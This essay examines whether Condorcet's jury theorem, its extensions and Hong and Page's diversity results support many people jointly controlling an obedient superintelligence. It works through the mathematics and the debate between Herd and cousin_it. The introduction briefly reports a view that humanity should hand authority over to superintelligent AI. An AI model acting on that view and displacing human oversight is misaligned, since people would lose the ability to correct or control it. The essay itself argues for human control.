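# Jury theorems and the wisdom of crowds as arguments for collective control of superintelligence

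## What is the statistical argument for putting many people in charge of a superintelligence?

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. Mills reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (2026) that recent breakthroughs in mathematics and reasoning have convinced people inside the AI industry that one is close. If such a system followed human instructions, its controller would be the person or group whose decisions it carried out. That could be one person, such as the head of a company or a country. It could also be a small group like a board of directors, a state acting through its ordinary institutions, or a whole electorate. Under collective control, many people jointly decide, by a fixed rule, what one superintelligence does. People defend this arrangement on several grounds,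 including fairness. The statistical argument examined here is that large groups judge better than individuals, and that pooling many people's wishes makes extreme outcomes rarer.

This discussion assumes that the system does what its controller decides. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee this, and some people would not want it. According to Mills, some employees of the AI company Anthropic expect humanity to hand authority to superintelligent systems and think that in many cases it should. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes", as Castro reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). If people did hand authority over, it would matter much less how many of them had held it before. If we assume for the sake of argument that the system obeys, the remaining question is how many people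 should decide what it does.

### The statistics in plain words

The probability of an event is a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). One can read it as the share of similar cases in which the event happens.

The other terms are easier to see in an example. Imagine a scale for futures that runs from +10, about as good as anyone can picture, down to −10, a horror. Five people would each steer a superintelligence toward a different future, and the five futures score 6, 5, 4, 3 and −8. The average is the sum divided by five, which is 2. The median is the middle score when they stand in order, which is 4. If a lottery made one of the five the sole controller, the probability of getting the −8 would be 0.2. A system that aimed at the average or the median would avoid it. (This treats futures as things one can blend, like budgets. Some choices are yes or no, and there is nothing halfway.)

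A fanatical minority can pull the average further by becoming more extreme, but this doesn't move the median. A fanatical majority, however, determines the median. If the person at −8 moved to −10, the average would drop to 1.6 and the median would stay at 4. If three of the five people were at −8, the median would also be −8, while the average would be −2.6.

Variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean, which here is (16 + 9 + 4 + 1 + 100) / 5 = 26. Most of that comes from the person at −8. Suppose we draw 100 people at random to share control from a large population with a fifth of its people at each of the five scores. The variance of an average of *n* independent draws is the variance of one draw divided by *n*, so it falls from 26 to 0.26. The average of the hundred will usually lie within about half a point of 2, and it will fall below zero in fewer than one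 group in a thousand.

If finding one person at −8 makes it more likely that the next is there too, their views are correlated, and dividing by *n* overstates the benefit. In the extreme case, all hundred people share one view, whatever it is, and their average has a variance of 26, the same as a single ruler's.

### The premises

People have made this argument about superintelligence mostly in informal remarks. The version below is a reconstruction that combines those remarks with more formal work on juries and elections.

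1. One superintelligence does what its controller decides, and some of those decisions are so large that a bad one would be a disaster, perhaps a permanent one.
2. For some of those decisions one option really is better, whoever decides and however they vote.
3. Each person is more likely than not to recognise the better option, people's mistakes do not go together, and people vote for what they believe.
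4. So a large group is more likely than a small one to reach the correct decision.
5. People also want different things, and a few want things that nearly everyone else would find terrible.
6. A rule that pools wishes leaves any one person with little influence over the result.
7. So pooling many people's judgements or wishes makes extreme outcomes rarer.
8. So, other things being equal, many people should control a superintelligence rather than one or a few.

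In the list above, line 4 is the accuracy claim and line 7 is the damping claim. The accuracy claim is older. The Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem supporting it in 1785, the first of what are now called jury theorems, which relate the chance that a majority is correct to the size of the group and the properties of its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) distinguishes this claim from the bolder claim that enormous groups are infallible, which it rejects as untenable. No line in the list depends on the bolder claim.

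Either claim can hold without the other. Suppose an electorate votes yes or no on letting a superintelligence make some irreversible change to the world. A large electorate might well be right more often than a committee, but there is no damping, because everyone suffers the full disaster when it is wrong. Damping can also occur without accuracy. If nearly everyone gives too little weight to the suffering of animals, pooling their wishes will screen out the unusually cruel and the unusually compassionate, but it will still produce the common mistake every time.

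Damping removes unusually good rulers along with unusually bad ones. This is worthwhile if the middle of the distribution is tolerable and the worst rulers would do more harm than the best would do good. If the middle were a catastrophe, gambling on one unusual person might be better. In part of the model in Forethought's *The value of moral diversity*, for instance, adding powerholders beyond a certain number reduces variance without changing the expected value (the average over many repetitions).

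### Who makes the argument

Seth Herd (2026) makes one of the clearest statements of the damping claim for superintelligence in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The essay argues that a single person securely in charge of an obedient artificial superintelligence (ASI) would probably rule well, but a footnote grants that a small, cooperative group would have one large advantage. If the system's design left its controllers nothing to gain from fighting each other, "roughly averaging those people's desires would eliminate most of the risk" of truly horrible values winning. In the main text, Herd adds that it would be much better still if the group took direction from the public.

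Herd gives no calculation, but his own numbers allow one. He puts the risk of a truly horrible ruler at 1% to 10% for the individuals most likely to gain control. Take 10%, and suppose that five people each carry that risk separately and decide by majority, which is easier to compute than an average of desires. A horrible decision now needs at least three horrible people:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

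The risk falls from 10% to under 1%, or from 1% to about one in 100,000. This removes most of the risk, provided the five people are drawn independently. Five friends who seized power together are not independent draws, and if all five are alike, a 10% risk stays at 10%.

In *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, Tyler John (2025) proposes aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI, usually meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work) to a process that responds to the values of every person, rather than a small group, and to how strongly each person holds them. Under this process, 51% of people could not simply overrule the other 49%, and an arbitrary dictator could not decide the future. It would also allow what John calls "moral hedging", which extends the damping claim from rulers to moral theories. If every moral theory has some influence,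 no single wrong theory can determine the outcome and destroy everything of value.

The main objection to John is that "responsive to everyone's values" describes a goal without a procedure for reaching it. Almost anyone would welcome a process that captured what every person wants, but any process that someone could actually run has to make trade-offs, which may be ugly. In discussion John has favoured something like Nash bargaining, which multiplies together each party's gain from an option, compared with some default outcome, and picks the option with the largest product.

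The result then depends heavily on the default. Suppose a universalist cares about suffering everywhere, and a localist cares only about what happens close to home. Compared with the status quo, option A brings the universalist a gain of 2 and the localist a gain of 10, while option B brings them 4 and 6. Multiplying the gains, B wins by 24 to 20. Now suppose the default is the worst possible world, which the universalist rates 10,000 points below the status quo and the localist only 2 points below. The gains become 10,002 and 12 for A, and 10,004 and 8 for B, so A wins by about 120,000 to 80,000, even though neither person's preferences have changed. John agrees that this is a problem, and expects that any workable version will have to sacrifice something.

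The accuracy claim has support among epistemic democrats, political theorists who defend democracy on the ground that it tends to find good answers. One of them, Landemore (2012), argues in *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters* that, other things being equal, democracy maximises a people's chances of choosing rightly and so has an edge over any form of rule by the few. She attributes this more to variety in how people think than to their number. She concedes that majority rule amplifies prejudices citizens share and can then do worse than one citizen picked at random, though she doubts that this worst case is likely in a liberal society that encourages dissent. Landemore writes about ordinary democratic politics, and the application to superintelligence is added in the reconstruction.

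Other calls for public control sound similar but rest on different grounds. Wheatley reported in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered...* (2026) that Altman, who runs OpenAI, fears a handful of companies or people will end up controlling AI, and wants people to "deeply control the future". In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) argue for democratic governance of AI, particularly where a decision affects society as a whole. These are mainly appeals to public involvement, trust and people's right to a say. They could hold even if crowds judged badly, so they are not evidence for the wisdom of crowds.

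### The case for a single ruler

If Herd is right to trust a single ruler, a crowd has less to improve on. He thinks most people wish others more good than ill, and that past rulers behaved badly largely because their power was never safe. A monarch who lost power could expect death or torture, perhaps for the family too. Rulers also needed their subjects' labour, and their advisers had strong incentives to flatter them. Herd attributes most of the suffering under dictatorships to incompetence, ignorance and greed. One of his examples is a Soviet regional party chief who promised Khrushchev he would triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that output was crippled for years.

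A loyal superintelligence would change all of this, because its owner would have no rivals to fear, no reason to take anything from anyone, and accurate advice on request. Making everybody rich would cost the owner almost nothing, so even slight goodwill would be enough, and the owner would have centuries to reconsider. The essay *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* also appeals to abundance, arguing that most people might end up all right even under a government monopoly. Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90% to 99%, but says his uncertainty is large.

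Herd's essay grew out of a written debate with another LessWrong contributor, cousin_it, who draws the opposite conclusion from the history. King Leopold II was good to Belgians and horrible to the Congolese at the same time, and the difference was how much power he had over each people. A ruler who needs nothing from his subjects may also find he has no use for them. Rulers also like yes-men, so the honest adviser Herd relies on may never get the job. Another reader accused Herd of wishful thinking, arguing that someone who hurts others whenever it brings a little profit or pleasure is exactly what people mean by evil, and that a richer world does not cure that. Herd replied that even powerful people usually have more empathy than sadism, that this is enough once there is no profit in hurting others, and that he had never called the option safe.

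No ruler has ever held this kind of power, so both sides are extrapolating, and the percentages are guesses. If Herd is right, the case for collective control as a way to damp extremes is stronger than the case for it as a way to make accurate decisions. He expects the typical ruler to do well and places the danger in the rare sadist or fanatic, which is the situation where damping helps most. But if one ruler can ask a superintelligence which option will work and get a truthful answer, a million voters can add little on questions of fact. They might still add something about which goals are worth pursuing.

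### One shared system or many separate ones

Much of the disagreement between Herd and cousin_it is about a different arrangement, in which many people each have their own powerful AI. cousin_it favours this, arguing that defences improve along with weapons, so if someone builds a virus in a basement, someone else's AI can find the cure. Herd thinks this arrangement is the greater danger, because once an AI can invent weapons or build a stronger AI, wide ownership rewards whoever is vicious enough to strike first, and preventing that would require surveillance of everybody. *Reimagining Democracy for AI* also warns of irreversible harm from unrestricted access, and proposes investing in democratic institutions as part of the remedy.

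Having many people decide jointly lowers the chance of a horrible outcome, but giving each of them a separate system can raise it. In the earlier example, five people each have a 10% chance of having horrible wishes. If they decide by majority what one system does, the chance of a horrible decision is 0.86%. If each owns a system that can do the damage alone, the chance of at least one bad owner is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With 100 people at 1% each, a horrible majority is almost impossible, but the chance of at least one horrible owner is 63%. Treating 41% and 63% as the chances of a horrible outcome assumes that nobody can stop a bad owner, which cousin_it disputes. Still, the damping claim only supports deciding together. It doesn't support handing out superintelligences, and it counts against doing so where one owner could do irreparable harm.

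Using a superintelligence is different from controlling it. An electorate could set the limits on one system and let everyone use it within those limits, much as AI companies today sell wide access to their models but choose the restrictions themselves.

### Competence, independence and sincere voting

Line 3 of the argument carries most of the weight of the accuracy claim, and it contains three conditions.

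Competence is a voter's probability of choosing the correct one of two options. For the argument to work, it has to exceed one half, at least on average, because if voters are wrong more often than right, a larger crowd is more likely to choose the wrong option. People have track records on questions like whether a defendant is guilty or whether it will rain, but nobody has one on what a superintelligence should do over the next thousand years.

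Voters are independent when knowing whether one is right doesn't help predict whether another is. A secret ballot does not guarantee independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that voters who never influence one another can still go wrong together through a common cause, such as a shared piece of misleading evidence. The damping claim also needs some independence, because a hundred controllers who all take their wishes from one preacher are statistically equivalent to one controller.

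Sincere voting means voting for the option one's own information favours, regardless of how others vote. A voter who stands to gain from how a superintelligence distributes wealth has an obvious motive to vote insincerely, and even jurors who all want the right verdict can have reasons to vote against their own judgement.

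## What does Condorcet's jury theorem prove?

Condorcet wanted to know when one could trust the majority verdict of an assembly or a court to be true. His theorem of 1785 answers the question for the simplest kind of vote. According to Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), Laplace gave the first formal proof in 1812, and scholars then forgot the result until Duncan Black rediscovered it in the twentieth century. The modern statement, close to the one that Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, made standard, has these premises:

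- There are two options, and exactly one of them is correct.
- Every voter has the same competence *p*, which is above one half and below 1.
- The votes are independent.
- The option with more than half the votes wins. (The number of voters, *n*, is odd, so ties cannot happen.)

It follows that the probability that the majority is correct rises with every increase in *n* and tends to 1 as *n* grows without limit. These results are usually called increasing reliability and infallibility, respectively. Sincere voting is an unstated premise, because *p* describes how people vote, which reflects how well they judge only if they vote according to their judgment.

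### The formula

Take any particular set of *k* voters. Because the votes are independent, the probability that exactly these voters are right and everyone else is wrong is *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Write C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* people out of *n*. The probability of a correct majority is then

Pₙ = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, adding up every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*.

With three voters at *p* = 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, since any of the three could be the one who errs. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648, modestly better than a single voter's 0.6.

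Larger groups gain much more accuracy, at a rate that depends on how far *p* is from one half. List and Goodin (2001) calculated the group figures below for *p* = 0.60 and 0.51 in *Epistemic Democracy*, and the other rows come from the same formula.

| Competence | 1 voter | 11 voters | 101 voters | 1,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.98 | above 0.999 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.999 |
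| 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.26 |

If 1,000 independent voters each have a 0.51 probability of being right, the majority is wrong about a quarter of the time. Dietrich and Spiekermann put the probability that a majority of 100,000 such voters is right at 0.99999999987.

### Why a larger group does better

Suppose *n* people have voted and two more arrive. They can change the result only if a single vote separates the two sides. If the correct option is one vote behind, it wins when both newcomers are right. If it is one vote ahead, it loses when both are wrong. Writing *m* for (*n* + 1)/2, the smallest majority, the chance of a rescue minus the chance of a spoiled result comes to

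Pₙ₊₂ − Pₙ = C(*n*, *m*) × [*p*(1 − *p*)]ᵐ × (2*p* − 1).

Everything on the right-hand side is positive when *p* is above one half, so the larger group is always more reliable. The gains shrink as the group grows. At *p* = 0.6, going from one voter to three adds 0.048, and going from three to five adds about 0.035.

### Why reliability tends to certainty

The argument uses the law of large numbers, by which the average of many independent draws settles near its expected value. If each vote scores 1 when right and 0 when wrong, the average score is the share of correct votes. This share has mean *p* and variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The same division by *n* made the average of a hundred controllers so stable in the earlier example.

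The majority is wrong only if this share lands at least *p* − ½ below its mean. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any quantity with a variance, caps the chance of landing at least a distance *d* from the mean at the variance divided by *d*². So

probability of a wrong majority ≤ *p*(1 − *p*) / [*n*(*p* − ½)²].

For any fixed *p* above one half, the bound shrinks toward zero as *n* grows. At *p* = 0.51, it equals 2,499/*n*, or about 0.0025 for a million voters. The true probability is far smaller, but the bound is enough for the proof.

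### When voters are worse than chance

If *p* is below one half, the factor 2*p* − 1 is negative, so every additional pair of voters makes the group less reliable and the best electorate is one person. Swapping the labels on the options shows this without algebra. People who pick the correct option 49% of the time pick the wrong one 51% of the time, so by the same theorem, adding more of them makes the majority more likely to pick the wrong option. A majority of 1,001 such voters is right only about 26% of the time, and a majority of 100,000 almost never.

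To know which situation a society is in, we need evidence from outside the election. Goodin and the philosopher David Estlund note that if 60% of a large electorate support one proposition and 40% the other, average competence must be either 0.60 or 0.40.

A large lead doesn't help with this either. If the two options were equally likely to be correct before the vote, a lead of *d* votes makes the odds in favour of the winner [*p*/(1 − *p*)]ᵈ. At *p* = 0.51, a lead of 100 votes gives odds of about 55 to 1 that the winner is correct, but at *p* = 0.49 it gives the same odds that the winner is wrong. The size of the electorate doesn't affect these odds, so they are the same for a lead of 100 among 300 million voters as among 300. Few people would put that much faith in such a close national vote, which is some reason to doubt that real votes are independent in the way the theorem requires.

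### Unequal competence

Real voters differ in competence, and the majority in a small group can be right less than half the time even when average competence is above one half. Suppose one of three people is always right and the other two are each right 28% of the time, so average competence is 0.52. The majority is correct whenever at least one of the weaker two is right, which has probability 1 − 0.72² = 0.4816. Conversely, if two people are each right 72% of the time and the third is always wrong, average competence is only 0.48, but the majority is right 51.84% of the time.

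These oddities come from lopsided distributions. Grofman and colleagues report that if competence is spread symmetrically around its average, the theorem holds with the average in place of *p*. Large groups don't need even this symmetry. Owen, Grofman and Feld (1989), in *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, worked out which distributions make a majority most and least reliable for a given average. They concluded that as the group grows, its reliability tends to 1 if the average is above one half and to 0 if it is below. If the average is exactly one half, a large group's reliability can be anywhere from 0.39 to 0.61.

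Average competence above one half is usually enough, by the Chebyshev argument. However much independent voters differ in competence, the variance of the share of correct votes is at most 1/(4*n*), so the share settles near average competence as the group grows. But the average must not approach one half too quickly. If each new voter is closer to a coin toss than the last, and the decline is fast enough, the majority's reliability can fall toward one half. *When is Condorcet's Jury Theorem valid?* (Berend and Paroush, 1998) gives the exact conditions for the limit to hold. Roughly, the expected lead of the correct option has to grow faster than the random fluctuation in the count, which is of the order of √*n*.

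Boland proved in 1989 that the majority of a group of n people is more reliable than its average member whenever average competence exceeds 1/2 + 1/(2n), as Kanazawa (1998) reports in *A brief note on a further refinement of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*. That threshold is two thirds for a group of three, and 0.505 for a body of 100 such as the US Senate. Kanazawa adds that above the threshold, a group whose members differ in competence does better than a uniform group with the same average. Three people at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 reach a correct majority with probability 0.80, compared with 0.784 for three people at 0.7.

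A majority that is more reliable than its average member can still be less reliable than a ruler or a board with unusually good judgement. If someone with competence 0.9 sits on a committee with two people at 0.6, the majority is right with probability 0.792, so the expert would do better alone. A larger group can match the expert, but it takes about 40 independent voters at 0.6, or about 4,100 at 0.51.

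When competence is unequal, infallibility holds more easily than increasing reliability, but the accuracy claim depends on increasing reliability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one way to recover it, which is to compare groups whose members are chosen at random from the population. If the population is very large, each randomly chosen member is right with a probability equal to the population's average competence, so the original theorem applies. This argument supports choosing a large random group over a small one, but not over a group of experts identified in advance.

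### More than two options

Many choices about a superintelligence would have more than two options. List and Goodin extended the theorem to plurality rule, under which the option with the most votes wins even without a majority. They assume that exactly one option is correct, that voters are independent, and that each voter is more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one. A voter can meet this last condition with a chance of being correct well below one half. Under these assumptions, the correct option is the most likely winner, and its probability of winning tends to 1 as the electorate grows.

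Suppose each voter chooses the correct option A with probability 0.40, and the wrong options B and C with probabilities 0.35 and 0.25. With three voters, A wins if it gets at least two votes:

0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.352

The same calculation gives B a 0.282 probability of winning and C a 0.156 probability. The remaining 0.21 is the probability of a three-way tie. A is the most likely winner, but its probability of winning is still below one half. List and Goodin, who count a tie as a failure, found that this probability rises to 0.410 with 11 voters, 0.692 with 101 and 0.965 with 1,001. With 1,001 voters, A receives about 400 votes on average and B about 350. This gap of 50 votes is nearly twice its typical random variation of 27, so B rarely catches up.

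When voters are barely more accurate than a random guess, group accuracy again rises slowly as voters are added. If each of 1,001 voters has a 0.34 probability of choosing the correct option and a 0.33 probability of choosing each of the other two, the correct option wins only 48.9% of the time. List and Goodin also compared plurality voting with four rules that use voters' full rankings, such as the Borda count, which awards points by rank. With 51 voters and probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, plurality selected the correct option 67% of the time, and the other rules did so between 74% and 78% of the time. List and Goodin concluded that the choice of rule matters little for accuracy once the electorate is reasonably large.

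The requirement that the correct option beat each rival separately is easy to violate by accident. If a ballot has two nearly identical good plans that each attract 30% of voters and one bad plan that attracts 40%, a large electorate using plurality rule is almost sure to choose the bad plan, even though most voters favour a good one. Whoever writes the list of options for a superintelligence could therefore lead a competent electorate to the wrong choice without changing anyone's mind.

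### Increasing reliability without infallibility

If Condorcet's premises held for modern democracies, those democracies would almost never be wrong on a yes-or-no question of fact. Dietrich and Spiekermann take this as a sign that something is wrong with the premises. In their example of a common cause, a government asks a panel of economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, and the same data influence all their answers. If the data make the banks look healthy when they aren't, most of the panel will be wrong, and adding more economists who have read the same data won't help.

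Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore assume independence only within a given problem, which they define to include all the common causes of people's votes. This makes independence much more believable, but competence now varies from problem to problem. It is above one half on easy problems and below one half on difficult ones, where the evidence is misleading. A very large group therefore gets nearly all the easy problems right and nearly all the difficult ones wrong. If 80% of problems are easy and 20% are difficult, the group's reliability approaches 0.8 as it grows.

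Their new competence premise is that, for any amount ε, voters face problems on which their competence is ½ + ε at least as often as problems on which it is ½ − ε. This is enough to preserve increasing reliability. Suppose competence is 0.6 on 80% of problems and 0.4 on the other 20%, and let P be the probability that a majority is right at competence 0.6. By the swap of labels, a majority at 0.4 is right with probability 1 − P. Overall reliability is

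0.8 × P + 0.2 × (1 − P) = 0.2 + 0.6 × P

which rises whenever P rises. One voter is right 56% of the time, 11 voters 65% and 101 voters 79%, and no group exceeds 80%.

High average competence would not be enough to make large groups reliable. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe voters who are right 99% of the time on easy problems and 49% of the time on difficult ones, where half the problems are easy and half are difficult. A single voter is right 74% of the time. A very large group is right only about half the time, because its majority is almost certain to be wrong on the difficult problems. Their premise rules this case out, since competence of 49% is common in it and competence of 51% never occurs.

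So "larger groups are more reliable" is a claim about an average over many problems, and it needs an argument that difficult problems don't outweigh easy ones. For an irreversible decision that happens only once, the ceiling matters more. If there is a 20% chance that the available evidence misleads people, an electorate of any size still faces about a 20% chance of disaster. (How much voters' errors coincide in practice is a separate question.)

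### One decision by an electorate controlling a superintelligence

Suppose 100 million people vote on whether a superintelligence should make some irreversible change to the world, and all of Condorcet's premises hold. If each voter's competence is 0.51, the chance of a wrong decision is practically zero. If it is 0.5001, the majority is still right about 98% of the time. A ruler with a competence of 0.9 would be more than four times as likely as that majority to choose wrongly, and a board of eleven people with a competence of 0.6 each would be wrong about a quarter of the time.

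The theorem supports large groups over small ones, but it is a weaker argument for including everybody. At a competence of 0.55, the majority of a random sample of 1,001 people is already right with probability 0.999, so the other 99,999,000 voters can add at most a tenth of a percentage point. Including the full electorate improves accuracy mainly when each voter is barely better than a coin flip. A small mistake about competence also matters most in that case, because the same electorate would make the wrong choice about 98% of the time if competence were 0.4999 rather than 0.5001.

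## What do the theorems about diverse groups add?

In Condorcet's theorem, voters differ only in competence, and how they reach their answers makes no difference. The social scientist Scott Page has popularised two results in which other differences between people matter. One concerns averaging people's guesses about a number, and the other concerns groups searching for a better solution to a problem. Landemore uses both in her case for democracy.

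### Averaging guesses

Suppose *n* people guess a quantity whose true value is θ. Write *s*ᵢ for the guess of person *i* and *c* for the average guess. Each person's error splits into two parts:

*s*ᵢ − θ = (*s*ᵢ − *c*) + (*c* − θ)

Now square both sides and average over everyone. The cross term, 2(*s*ᵢ − *c*)(*c* − θ), averages to zero, because people's deviations from their own average cancel out. Rearranging what remains gives

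(*c* − θ)² = average of (*s*ᵢ − θ)² − average of (*s*ᵢ − *c*)²

The squared error of a group's average guess equals the average squared error of the individual guesses minus the variance of the guesses. Page calls this the diversity prediction theorem and uses the variance as the measure of diversity. Romaniega (2023) points out in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* that it is a version of Pythagoras's theorem.

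Suppose the true value is 10 and three people guess 8, 12 and 16. Their average guess is 12, which has a squared error of 4. The individual squared errors are 4, 4 and 36, which average 14.67. The guesses differ from their own average by 4, 0 and 4, so their variance is (16 + 0 + 16) / 3 = 10.67. Subtracting this variance from the average individual error gives 14.67 − 10.67 = 4, the squared error of the average guess.

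This is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any guesses, even if they are correlated or the members are incompetent. Since a variance can't be negative, the squared error of the average guess is never larger than the average of the members' squared errors. Averaging is therefore at least as good a bet as trusting one member picked at random.

The identity doesn't guarantee that the average guess is accurate. If all three people had guessed 100 higher, the average would be off by 102, because averaging cannot remove a bias that everyone shares. The average also doesn't have to beat the best member, and in the example it only ties with the people who guessed 8 and 12.

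Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby published the same identity in 1995 for groups of neural networks whose outputs are averaged with weights. They called the variance term the "ambiguity". One can calculate it without knowing the true value. If a group's guesses have a variance of 10.67, their average squared error must be at least 10.67. Wide disagreement therefore means that individual guesses have a large average error, but it doesn't show whether those errors cancel.

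Individual errors did cancel in Francis Galton's article *Vox Populi* (1907), the classic illustration of the wisdom of crowds. Visitors to a livestock show in Plymouth paid sixpence each to guess what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing, with prizes for the closest guesses. The ox weighed 1,198 pounds. The median of the 787 usable guesses was 1,207, and the mean, which Galton gave in a later letter, was 1,197. A quarter of the guesses were below 1,162 and a quarter above 1,236, so half the competitors were off by more than 36 pounds, while the mean was off by one.

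By the identity, nearly all of the competitors' average squared error was variance. This was because the guesses that were too high almost balanced those that were too low, which algebra alone doesn't guarantee. The crowd included butchers and farmers, everyone was competing for a prize, and nobody was campaigning for a particular weight.

Adding diversity does not always reduce collective error. Landemore has written that one more unit of diversity reduces it by as much as one more unit of average ability. That is correct if the other term in the identity stays fixed, but as Romaniega objects, changing people's guesses generally changes both terms. If the person who guessed 16 guesses 22 instead, the variance more than triples, to 34.67, but the squared error of the average rises from 4 to 16.

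Improving one member's guess can also hurt the group. If the person who guessed 8 switches to the exact answer, 10, the average moves to 12.67 and its squared error rises to 7.11, because the group has lost the low guess that offset the high one. Romaniega quotes one of Page's books, where Page warns that it makes little sense to pick the most diverse group available, since such a group must also have a high average error.

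### Searching for a better solution

When people solve a problem together, one person can build on another's partial solution. Page says in *Making the Difference* that diversity helps problem solving for this reason, and not because it spreads risk the way a varied portfolio of shares does. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, turned the idea into a theorem, usually known by the slogan "diversity trumps ability".

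Their model has a finite set of possible solutions, each with a value, and exactly one best solution. A problem-solver is a rule that starts from any solution and ends at the one where that solver gets stuck. A group passes the current solution around until nobody can move on from it. Hong and Page assume that:

- No solver ever moves to a worse solution, and a solver who is stuck gains nothing by trying again.
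- No solver reaches the best solution from every starting point.
- For every solution except the best, some solver in the population can move on from it.
- One solver has a higher average score than any other.

It follows that, with probability one, there are a group size *N*₁ and a larger size *N* such that *N*₁ randomly drawn solvers do better than the best *N*₁ solvers from a separate random draw of *N*.

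A small example from Romaniega's paper illustrates the proof. It has four solutions and three kinds of solver, and the table shows the solution at which each solver stops.

| Start | Value | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | b | a | b |
| b | 0.50 | b | c | b |
| c | 0.75 | d | c | c |
| d | 1.00 | d | d | d |

Averaged over the four starting points, solver 1 scores 0.75 and the others score 0.6875 each. A random draw of ten solvers, with every kind equally likely and unlimited copies of each, includes both solver 1 and solver 2 about 97% of the time. Any group with both of them always reaches d. Starting from a, for example, solver 1 moves to b, solver 2 moves to c, and solver 1 moves to d.

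If we draw a hundred solvers, about 33 will be copies of solver 1, so the ten best will all be copies of solver 1. Starting from a or b, they all get stuck at b, and together they score 0.75, the same as one of them alone.

The general proof works the same way. A large enough random group almost surely contains every kind of solver, and such a group can get stuck only at the best solution. A large enough pool contains so many copies of the top solver that they fill every place in the "best" group. That group does no better than the top solver alone, which by assumption sometimes fails.

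Hong and Page also ran simulations with groups of more ordinary size. They placed 2,000 points on a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver had an ordered list of three step sizes from 1 to 12. A solver with the list (1, 4, 11) checks the point one place ahead, then four, then eleven, moves whenever the new point has a higher value, and stops when none of the three steps leads to a higher value.

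Over 50 trials, ten random solvers working together averaged 94.53 and the ten best averaged 92.56. The ten best had similar lists, so they tended to get stuck in the same places. Random solvers were also almost as good individually as the best ones in this model. In one representative run, the best solver scored 87.3 alone and the worst scored 84.3.

### Landemore's argument for including everyone

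Landemore (2013) relies on these results to argue that variety in how people think often matters more than individual competence when groups solve problems. Unforeseen political problems keep arising, so nobody can know in advance whose way of thinking a society will need. The easiest way to be sure of having it is to include everybody, a step she calls the "Numbers Trump Ability" theorem. Where whole populations can't deliberate together, she favours choosing representatives by lot.

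In a later exchange with the philosopher Jason Brennan, which Romaniega quotes, Landemore adds that deliberation filters out bad contributions, so an uninformed participant may delay the result but won't spoil it. This argument applies easily to the control of a superintelligence, which would raise problems nobody has foreseen. Its strength depends on how much of Hong and Page's result withstands criticism.

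### The dispute over the theorem

The mathematician Abigail Thompson showed in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem was false as Hong and Page stated it. Suppose solutions b and c have the same value and d is the best solution. One solver moves from b to c, another moves from c back to b, and nobody moves from either to d. Some solver can always move from b or c, as the third assumption requires, but a group that starts at b alternates between b and c and never reaches d.

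Daniel Kuehn replied in 2017 that the theorem needs only a tie-breaking rule, since shoppers who are indifferent between an apple and an orange still buy one. Romaniega correctly answers that the group fails because nobody in it knows how to get to d, not because it can't choose between b and c. Ruling out ties does repair the theorem, as does requiring that, for every solution short of the best, somebody can find a strictly better one.

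Thompson's more serious objection is that the repaired theorem is trivial. The random group contains every kind of solver, including the best one, while the other group consists of copies of a single solver. If a whole team can always finish a task that no member can finish alone, the team will unsurprisingly do better. The clones are also unrealistic, since copies of an algorithm might all paint the same wall of a house, whereas people would divide up the work. Thompson concludes that the theorem doesn't apply to hiring, because an employer can't draw thousands of copies of each applicant.

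Landemore and Sakai (2024), in *Revisiting Plato's Cave*, a conference draft, reply that every theorem's conclusion is already contained in its premises, Condorcet's included, and can still surprise people. That is fair, but Condorcet's premises don't mention large groups being reliable, and deriving that conclusion takes some mathematics. Hong and Page come much closer to assuming their result. Their theorem can't be evidence that real experts all get stuck in the same place, because the experts in their contest do so as a result of how they set it up.

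Romaniega takes the triviality charge further, but he is wrong to say that, in the example above, a group without solver 1 could not outperform solver 1. Solvers 2 and 3 together get from a or b to c, which gives them an average of 0.8125, compared with solver 1's 0.75. Two weaker solvers with different strengths can beat the best one without its help, so the example contains a real benefit of diversity.

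His objection to the assumption that nobody ever makes a solution worse is stronger. To test the assumption, he constructs a theorem with the opposite conclusion. In his "ability" group, no member ever makes a solution worse, and at each unsolved point exactly one member offers something different. His "diversity" group offers far more ways to improve, but one member makes one particular solution worse, and the group deadlocks when two members keep undoing each other's changes. The ability group always finds the best solution, while the diversity group sometimes doesn't.

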